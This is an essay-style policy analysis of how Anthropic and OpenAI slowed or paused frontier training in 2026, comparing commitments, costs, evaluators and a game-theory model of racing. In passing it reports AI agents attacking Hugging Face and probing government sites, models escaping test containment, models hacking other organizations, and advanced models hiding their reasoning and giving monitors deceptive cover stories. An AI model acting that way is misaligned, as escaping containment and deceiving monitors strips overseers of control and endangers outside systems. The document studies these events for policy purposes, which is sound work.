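Anthropic made a promise of this kind in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, explains that the policy defined a series of capability levels and the safeguards each would require to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which acknowledged that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

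Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026, in version 3 of the policy. The policy now describes both Anthropic's own plans and what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic wrote that the change was "driven by a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers. According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

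This is the logic of the two-firm race, and it may be correct, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic also had rivals. The main change was that a pause would cost more. By early 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was about a hundred times what it had been in 2023, and its models were much more capable.

A company that no longer expects to keep a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to break it later, since governments and rivals can then plan around what the company will do. But people had relied on Anthropic's old policy, and Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Many now expected it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

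Within months, Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own warning threshold for automated research, according to METR. This didn't oblige Anthropic to stop training, because it had withdrawn its promise. The old policy might not have required a pause either, since METR thought the catastrophic risk was low.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

On June 4, 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be designing and training their own successors within two years. It called on the major AI laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, but did not promise to stop alone, so the call requires nothing of Anthropic unless its rivals accept it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale days earlier.

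In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, were among them. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories didn't ask anyone to change pace now.

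In August, when OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers "must slow the pace", citing the recent speed-up in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

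Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and hack, so researchers can study how this happens and how to prevent it. He believed an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

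Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access to its work, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law does generally restrict agreements between rivals to limit production.

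Parekh recalls in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the September essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Altman had already discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a company meeting, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026). None of these statements committed a company to training more slowly.

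### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident as one reason for the company's August slowdown. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety policy.

The company did several things:

- Right after the incident, it stopped its most capable models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly and then reviewed each type of work separately.
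- It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practice tasks and get rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. That run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account on August 18.
- It extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the run.

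A second pause followed in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20, when a research model gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also links the pause to the model's escape, which was probably the main trigger.

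This pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and ended on October 1. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

Some changes outlasted the pause. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, says developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. It calls full "safety cases", like those for aircraft and nuclear plants, an aspiration.

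OpenAI hasn't published what the pauses cost, but its planned compute budget for 2026 sets an upper limit on the cost of the idle chips. A budget of $50 billion a year is about $137 million a day, so leaving every chip idle for 11 days would waste about $1.5 billion. The true figure must be much lower, since most chips could still be used to serve customers or for other research. The delay to new models may have cost more than the idle chips.

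OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. If those models used a tenth of OpenAI's compute (an illustrative share), the monitoring would cost $1 billion a year. The company said it wouldn't pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web.

These were real sacrifices, but they came mostly in response to accidents. OpenAI had warned about dangerous AI for years before it decided that all reinforcement learning runs with tools needed monitoring. The evidence about Astra's hacking ability is the best example of a warning that led to action before the model caused any harm. Even then, OpenAI was selling Astra by September 11, about five weeks after concluding that the model might have reached the critical level. Demand was so strong that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, a decision Siddiqui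 attributes to a shortage of compute.

### Anthropic's November delay

On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced that Anthropic had begun to slow down unilaterally. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. Because no incident prompted it, the delay is a better example than OpenAI's pauses of a developer acting on a forecast rather than reacting to an accident.

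Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because its systems for catching misuse weren't good enough, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling these delays "costly". According to Parekh, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment and security, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people.

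Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models almost twice as fast as before, six weeks now brings about as much progress as 11 weeks did at the old pace. But postponing a training run doesn't stop progress on algorithms, which Kaplan thinks have contributed more than compute to recent gains. The January run can use anything Anthropic's researchers discover in the meantime, so the company loses less than six weeks of progress. Moving the staff probably slows those discoveries, though how much depends on how many people remain.

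Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't think the delay would do it much harm. They may have expected fewer accidents or less hostile regulation, or been reacting to other news. Amodei couldn't have counted on that reaction when he decided to wait, and the delay still set the company back six weeks.

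In October, Amodei also defended Anthropic's earlier record. He said it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. Both decisions probably cost Anthropic revenue. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no choice.

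In June, Anthropic had called on laboratories to slow down or pause. In the November essay, Amodei favored slowing down enough to proceed safely, but he now described pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### Is a 14-day wait too short?

Amodei's most novel measure was a limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on making later models more capable. During that time, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

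The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that people will lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude. Even if research stopped completely during each wait, six 14-day waits would delay this by only 84 days. He would welcome three extra months of life if the only alternative were no extra time, but Anthropic could also stop building the technology.

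Amodei's own estimate of the time needed supports part of this objection. In September he hoped for an extra year or two.

| Measure | Total delay over six generations |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 84 days |
| The 14-day wait plus the six-week pretraining delay | 126 days, or about four months |
| A legal wait of 60 days | 360 days, or about a year |
| A legal wait of 90 days | 540 days, or about a year and a half |

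The proposed law would therefore provide roughly the delay Amodei says is useful, while Anthropic's voluntary steps would provide about four months at most. The real delay would be shorter in every row, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

A fixed wait becomes more restrictive as AI research speeds up. A 14-day wait adds about 8% to a generation that takes six months. If automated research shortened a generation to one month, the same wait would add almost 50%. It would also give people some time to examine a new model before it began working on its successor. The wait is therefore more useful for slowing runaway progress than for gaining time overall.

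Häggström also objects on moral grounds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei rejects the premise because he believes careful companies can make the risk very small. The two also disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped alone. Stopping could increase the danger if less careful rivals took the lead, but Häggström thinks it would also raise awareness of the danger.

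### Do good practices spread to rivals?

Amodei defends small steps taken by one company alone, arguing that competitors copy them in what he calls a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

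Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages rivals to copy its safety practices, but also to build superintelligence faster. He doesn't think the first effect makes up for the second, because he believes even the best safety practices in the industry are inadequate. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example without being in first place, so Anthropic could fall behind a little without losing all its influence.

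The evidence that AI developers copy each other's practices is mixed. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators in September, and the White House soon encouraged similar steps across the industry. OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did, which suggests that influence may run in both directions. But Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause is an important counterexample. Anthropic made it alone, hoping to set an example, and gave it up in 2026 because of what its competitors might do. Rivals seem most likely to copy practices that require little sacrifice, so they are probably least likely to copy a pause, which requires the most.

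Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear not to have announced comparable pauses in training. Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped from test environments during the summer, so both companies had a reason to consider pausing. Hassabis and Musk endorsed pacing, and Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, but these are opinions and requests. The companies may have delayed some work privately.

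### What employees think of the strongest models

Axios reported on November 24 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop.

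"Many" could mean a small minority or most of the research staff, so the report leaves unclear how common these doubts are. But it shows that people who work with the models are linking the danger to decisions their companies face now. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A model that customers never see can still attack computer systems or help build a more dangerous successor. Withholding it would reduce misuse by customers and cost the developer revenue, but would do little about recursive self-improvement unless the developer also limited its own use of the model.

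### Which acts cost something?

| Act | Cost to the developer |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise | No known pause in training before Anthropic withdrew it |
| The June call, the July statement and the September endorsements | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI's August measures | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning, a longer hold on its largest run, and continuing monitoring costs |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of training and evaluating its most capable models |
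| Anthropic's limits on releases | Lost or delayed sales of new models |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay and staff transfers | Up to six weeks or more of progress, and the capability work of over 100 people |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model in capability research |

Both companies have therefore given up time and money, which is hard to explain if their warnings are only marketing. But the delays are weeks long, far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants.

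The measures also fit some warnings better than others. OpenAI's pauses mainly addressed hacking and containment, and Anthropic's limits on releases addressed misuse. Both companies say that recursive self-improvement calls for great caution, but the only measure aimed directly at it is the 14-day wait, which is probably among the least burdensome in the table.

### Evaluators, laws and the White House accord

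Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In Amodei's plan, they check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By late November, Anthropic had brought in METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Johnson.

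Giving an evaluator access makes it harder for a developer to ignore its own warnings unnoticed. If staff conclude that a model is unsafe and executives continue anyway, the evaluator may be able to tell the public. But the evaluator can't order a pause, and the company may limit what the public sees, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence in October.

Amodei's proposed law would go further by having government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, with the power to block their release and further training if safety hadn't kept up with capabilities. He prefers this to a general cap on research compute because it would reward companies for making their models safer. It would also fix the main weakness of Anthropic's 2023 promise, since somebody else would decide when the condition had been met and Anthropic couldn't rewrite the rule once it hurt the business.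 Asking for a law that would bind his own company makes it more believable that competition is Amodei's real reason for not stopping alone.

Without such a law, Anthropic still decides for itself whether it has kept its promises. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. That is another promise to pause, but it has no threshold or deadline, and no outsider can say when it applies.

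The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, covers more companies. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Because the main American developers are acting together, none of them falls far behind the others by complying. But these deadlines don't limit how fast anyone can train a model. A company could also abandon the commitments if it found them too burdensome, as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause.

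## What best explains the gaps at AI developers?

OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed down for weeks at a time, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks safety research needs an extra year or two. Anthropic counts about 6% of its research compute as safety work, which is low given that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%. The company's compute purchases fit his timeline for AI progress only if revenue lags behind the technology.

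There are five main explanations. Developers may issue warnings as promotion without believing them. They may believe the warnings but be very unsure about them. A company that holds back alone may lose to its rivals. Most of the harm may fall on people outside the company. The employees who see the danger most clearly may not get through to the people who decide. The table shows what each explanation predicts, with a judgment in brackets of how well it fits what developers have done.

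| Explanation | Compute | Hiring | Safety spending | Slowing down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | Only what sales justify (fits Anthropic, not OpenAI) | Mostly to increase sales (partly fits) | Little beyond good publicity (partly fits) | No costly delays (doesn't fit) |
| Uncertainty | Less than the timeline suggests, with more rented later (fits Anthropic) | Continues (fits) | Generous, as insurance (doesn't fit) | Short delays to learn more (partly fits) |
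| Competition | As much as the company can afford (fits) | Fast (fits) | Less than under a rule for everyone (fits) | Brief when alone, with support for rules that bind rivals (mostly fits) |
| Harm to others | Limited only by the company's own financial risk (fits) | No clear prediction | Enough to protect the business (fits) | When the company itself is in trouble, with resistance to costly rules (partly fits) |
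| Muted warnings | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Low, because executives underrate the danger (partly fits) | Only after a visible accident (fits OpenAI better than Anthropic) |

Hiring is weak evidence for any one explanation over the others. Epoch AI found that 52% of Anthropic's open sales jobs and 55% of OpenAI's were in the United States, with the rest in Europe and Asia-Pacific. A company would build a worldwide sales force whether it regarded its warnings as advertising, needed money for compute, or wanted to stay ahead of its rivals.

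### Do developers believe their own warnings?

Critics who see the warnings as promotion disagree about whom the companies want to influence. Marx emphasizes the press and investors, while Lennard thinks the warnings distract the public from present harms. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning of extinction also advertises the product's power. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off" (Fortune, 2025).

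Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* applies this argument to Anthropic's June report on automating research. Anthropic reported that a model chose a better next step than a person 64% of the time, and the article points out that this result came from 129 moments. Anthropic had picked those moments because the person's choice left room for improvement. But Anthropic also admitted that its most striking figure, an eightfold rise in the code each engineer merged, almost certainly overstated the real gain. A company that only wanted to impress people would have had little reason to admit that.

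The same article called it "beyond obvious" that no developer this far into the race would ever slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training about two months later, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November. Both delays were short, but neither should have happened if the promotion explanation is correct.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, offers three kinds of evidence that the warnings are sincere:

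- Amodei was debating whether superintelligence might destroy humanity in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology.
- People with nothing to sell share the worry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.
- Some employees have given up money to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

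The 2013 debate is good evidence that Amodei formed his belief before he had a product to advertise. It is weaker evidence of why Anthropic publicizes the belief now, because a sincere warning can also be good marketing. Some of the people who left gave up shares, which shows what they believe, but those who stayed may think differently.

Karpf (2026) takes a middle position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. He also argues that Amodei's proposals for regulation all benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs.

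Anthropic's documents are better evidence than its leaders' biographies of whether the company used warnings to impress investors. If it did, it should have put the most dramatic ones in its prospectus, but it toned them down there. Securities law may explain that. It is harder to explain why Anthropic published a lower estimate of how much AI had sped up its research than its private estimate in August. A company trying to create excitement would have published the higher number.

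Promotion therefore explains little of Anthropic's behavior, though it may explain the timing and tone of some announcements. A developer could believe that powerful AI is coming but exaggerate the danger. It would buy compute just as a sincere company would, so only its safety spending and its willingness to slow down would reveal the exaggeration.

### Uncertainty fits compute better than safety

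Amodei is the main advocate of the uncertainty explanation. His uncertainty about when customers will pay is a good explanation of Anthropic's purchases, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI, which faces the same unknowns, planned to spend more on compute this year than it was earning.

A company can't explain both modest compute purchases and modest safety spending by saying that it isn't sure what will happen. The caution that justifies buying less compute than the central forecast suggests should also lead the company to do more safety research, because being unprepared for a catastrophe is far worse than running some unnecessary experiments.

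A developer could say that it doubts whether safety research works, which would justify a small budget even if the danger were certain. Anthropic's experiment with research agents counts against that doubt, but only for problems that have a measurable score.

### Competition and harm to others work together

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives both competition and harm to others as reasons for weak safety efforts. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two forces separately. He puts three competing developers into the model he used for safety compute, which runs from automated programming to AI that outperforms human experts. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. Finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of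 them have. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the hazard by at least:

*Required reduction* = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

The hazard is roughly the chance of catastrophe when that chance is small. *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is their monthly discount rate on profits, here 0.25%. *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds against a rival, here 7.5%, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, here half. With three developers, the required reduction in the hazard is about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three, they would accept any month of waiting that reduced the hazard by 0.25%.

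Gan then removes each force in turn. The length of the race in the second row follows from his formula for arrival dates.

| What drives the developers | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A prize for speed, and disregard for rivals' losses | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Only the prize for speed | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
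| Only disregard for rivals' losses | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither, because one rule binds everyone | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Neither competition nor counting only a third of the danger produces anything close to a full race on its own. Their effects multiply, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Competition therefore explains 91% of the extra risk if Gan removes it first, but 39% if he removes it second. The average of the two is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a full race is 25% instead of 75%.

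These figures can't show that competition drives real developers. Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes racing developers spend half their compute on research, so competition accounts for whatever the other forces in the model don't. If real developers hurried because they privately thought the danger was small, the model would still attribute their speed to the prize. When the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, no value of *κ* fits, because impatience for profits and disregard for rivals' losses are already enough to make developers race that fast. Amodei's range starts at 10%, below that threshold, although he doesn't tie it to the same period.

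"Harm to others" in this model also means harm to rival developers. Gan leaves the public's losses out of the calculation, so a developer that counted them would want to go even slower.

Attitudes to binding rules help distinguish the two explanations. A developer held back only by competition should want them, while a company that doesn't expect to bear the harm should resist them, as oil companies resisted limits on emissions. The evidence here points to competition. Amodei has proposed a law that could stop his own company from training. Altman and Brockman wrote on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that there was reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

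A week earlier, Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits that use perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. A company that wanted to escape a race would look for a measure like this, because an agreement only works if companies can tell who is breaking it.

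However, a developer can easily ask for limits and then propose details that weaken them. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He thought it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. OpenAI also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so it doesn't see the race only as a trap.

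Laboratory evidence also suggests that competition can make people reckless even when they bear the risk themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which unsafe steps brought faster progress but put the player who took them at risk. Players made more unsafe choices when they were behind, and neither the level of risk nor their personal attitude to risk mattered much. This is a reason to expect more caution from a leading company than from one that is behind, although corporate boards may not behave like people playing a game.

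Developers may race no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a disaster that hits every player equally. Each player faces the same loss whether it deploys first or lets a rival do so, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its choice. In the earlier example of two firms, by contrast, both slowed down if the loss was large enough, because a firm that slowed down made the catastrophe less likely. Whether a developer races therefore depends largely on whether it thinks its own restraint lowers the total risk.

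### Do the warnings reach the people in charge?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. It reports that researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profits over safety, and that several people at leading developers thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

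This resembles what happened at Nokia, except that Nokia's executives heard that their phones were nearly ready, while bad news about AI in general has evidently reached Amodei. His estimate of the danger is about as high as Hubinger's. Executives may still underrate the problems with a particular model, because they can accept a 10% risk for years without knowing how badly last week's tests went. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a deceptive "cover story".

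One story from OpenAI suggests that executives can hear a warning and still put other priorities first. In 2017 Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser, showed them a plan to prevent an arms race by forming a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley later told the New Yorker, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one person's memory of a meeting long ago, but if it is accurate, better reporting to executives wouldn't have changed the decision.

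Companies do soften warnings for outsiders. Calvin's list of complaints includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking other organizations were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back. Softening warnings can leave lawmakers less worried than executives, but it can't explain the executives' own decisions.

### What would the older cases predict?

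Kodak and Nokia had old businesses that their forecasts threatened. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such business, and they profit if their forecasts of powerful AI come true. In this respect they resemble Conner Peripherals, the new company that sold small disk drives while Seagate held back. Google is closer to Kodak because it earns most of its money from advertising, much of it shown alongside search results that AI could replace, but it is spending heavily on AI anyway.

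Exxon is a better guide to how developers might treat the harm they predict, because it made money from the activity that its scientists expected to warm the planet. The hospitals show that organizations can neglect even cheap protection against a rare disaster. Together, these cases suggest that developers will invest heavily in the capability they promise and lightly in preventing the harm they predict.

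The way developers divide their compute fits this explanation. For every dollar of research compute that Anthropic counted as safety in July, it spent about $16 on other research. OpenAI dissolved the team to which it had promised a fifth of its compute. But this is weak evidence, because almost any company, even a very careful one, spends more on its product than on safety.

A harder test is whether a company gives up something profitable because of the harm it predicts. Exxon kept selling oil and helped pay for a campaign against limits. AI developers have done better. OpenAI paused its largest training run, and Anthropic delayed releasing new models. According to Rojas, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that make its models more capable. They were only about 2% of its roughly 5,000 employees,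 but presumably a larger share of the people who build models. Amodei also lists strict biological safeguards and a 5% contribution of stock to a public benefit fund among the company's costly choices.

Some of this resembles Mobil raising its gas platform while publicly disputing climate science. Anthropic's delay was partly meant to improve "the security guarding its model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model and probably the company's most valuable property. The comparison is only partly fair, because better security also protects other people, whom thieves could harm with a stolen model.

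AI developers also differ from the older companies in ways that should make them more careful:

- Sasson's bosses at Kodak expected to retire before digital cameras mattered, whereas most of today's AI executives will probably still be in their jobs if Amodei's timeline is right.
- An AI catastrophe could kill the executives and their families, while Exxon's managers had little to fear personally from warming decades away.
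- A hospital can't stop a hurricane, but developers can make the disaster they predict less likely.

Short careers and indifference therefore explain less at AI developers than at Kodak or Exxon, and competition probably explains more. Because developers can change the outcomes they warn about, their warnings are also harder to check than Exxon's projections, which anyone can now compare with measured temperatures.

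### Is building carefully a way to act on the forecast?

Amodei argues that because many organizations can build powerful AI, the risk of disaster depends on how they build it and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. His "race to the top" is meant to lower that risk by influencing rivals. If it works, part of Anthropic's capabilities spending is also safety spending, because it gives the company that influence.

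Anthropic makes the world safer only if its good influence outweighs the effect of speeding up the field, and nobody has measured either effect. If its methods and example cut the danger by a fifth, but the competition it adds raises the danger by a quarter, the two effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and the world is no safer than if Anthropic didn't exist.

Amodei's argument would be stronger if rivals copied Anthropic's burdensome practices as well as its easy ones, for example by delaying a training run. It would also be stronger if Anthropic's models caused fewer serious accidents than its rivals' for the same amount of use. Amodei describes the incidents at developers other than OpenAI, including Anthropic, as less severe than the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. His description is weak evidence in his favor until someone publishes comparable accident rates.

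The argument would look false if Anthropic responded to every improvement in safety by going faster. Gan's model shows how this could happen. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and developers don't change their pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But each developer has less reason to hold back, so they raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%.

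Calvin thinks Anthropic's record already counts against it. He cites its enormous compute deals, its chip design team, its spending on automating research, and its withdrawn promise to pause. He also objects to its comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replies that the deals, chips and research are ordinary business that began before he called for pacing, and that the company needed flexibility in its safety policy. The point about timing is fair, but a company that cared only about winning would have made the same investments. Anthropic's future actions will be better evidence, starting with whether it begins the postponed training run in January if its safety work is still behind.

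Someone independent would have to judge that. Karpf doubts that evaluators working inside Anthropic can be independent, because they may earn far less than the staff around them and hope for a job there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. METR has shown some independence by taking no payment from Anthropic and disputing part of the company's risk report, but Anthropic still controls what METR can see and publish.

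The two sides of this dispute disagree about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's approach looks good if competent people who care about safety can solve the problem with current methods, and grim if the problem is much harder than that. If it is much harder, building carefully would still end badly. Amodei's promise to stop in that case means little unless some test result could convince him that alignment is that hard. Otherwise, the company's care would serve only to justify continuing to build.

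### Explanations that still look the same

Current evidence can't show whether developers spend little on safety because of competition or because the harm would fall on others. Both lead a developer to spend less than the public would want, and in Gan's model each strengthens the other. Developers' support for binding rules suggests that competition is a cause, but this evidence is weak because no such rule has yet burdened a developer much. Doubt about whether safety research works would also produce a budget like Anthropic's, even at a company that cared about everyone.

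A company trapped in a race is equally hard to distinguish from one that doesn't want to stop. Anthropic says it would pause if rivals near the frontier also paused in a way others could verify. An insincere company would set the same condition as a sincere one if it expected nobody to meet it.

Google, Meta and SpaceX have disclosed so little about their AI spending that almost any explanation could fit. Musk's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity could be promotion, a sincere belief that matters less to him than winning, or a number that doesn't affect SpaceX's budget. SpaceX has not announced a pause or published a figure for safety spending that would help rule any of these out.
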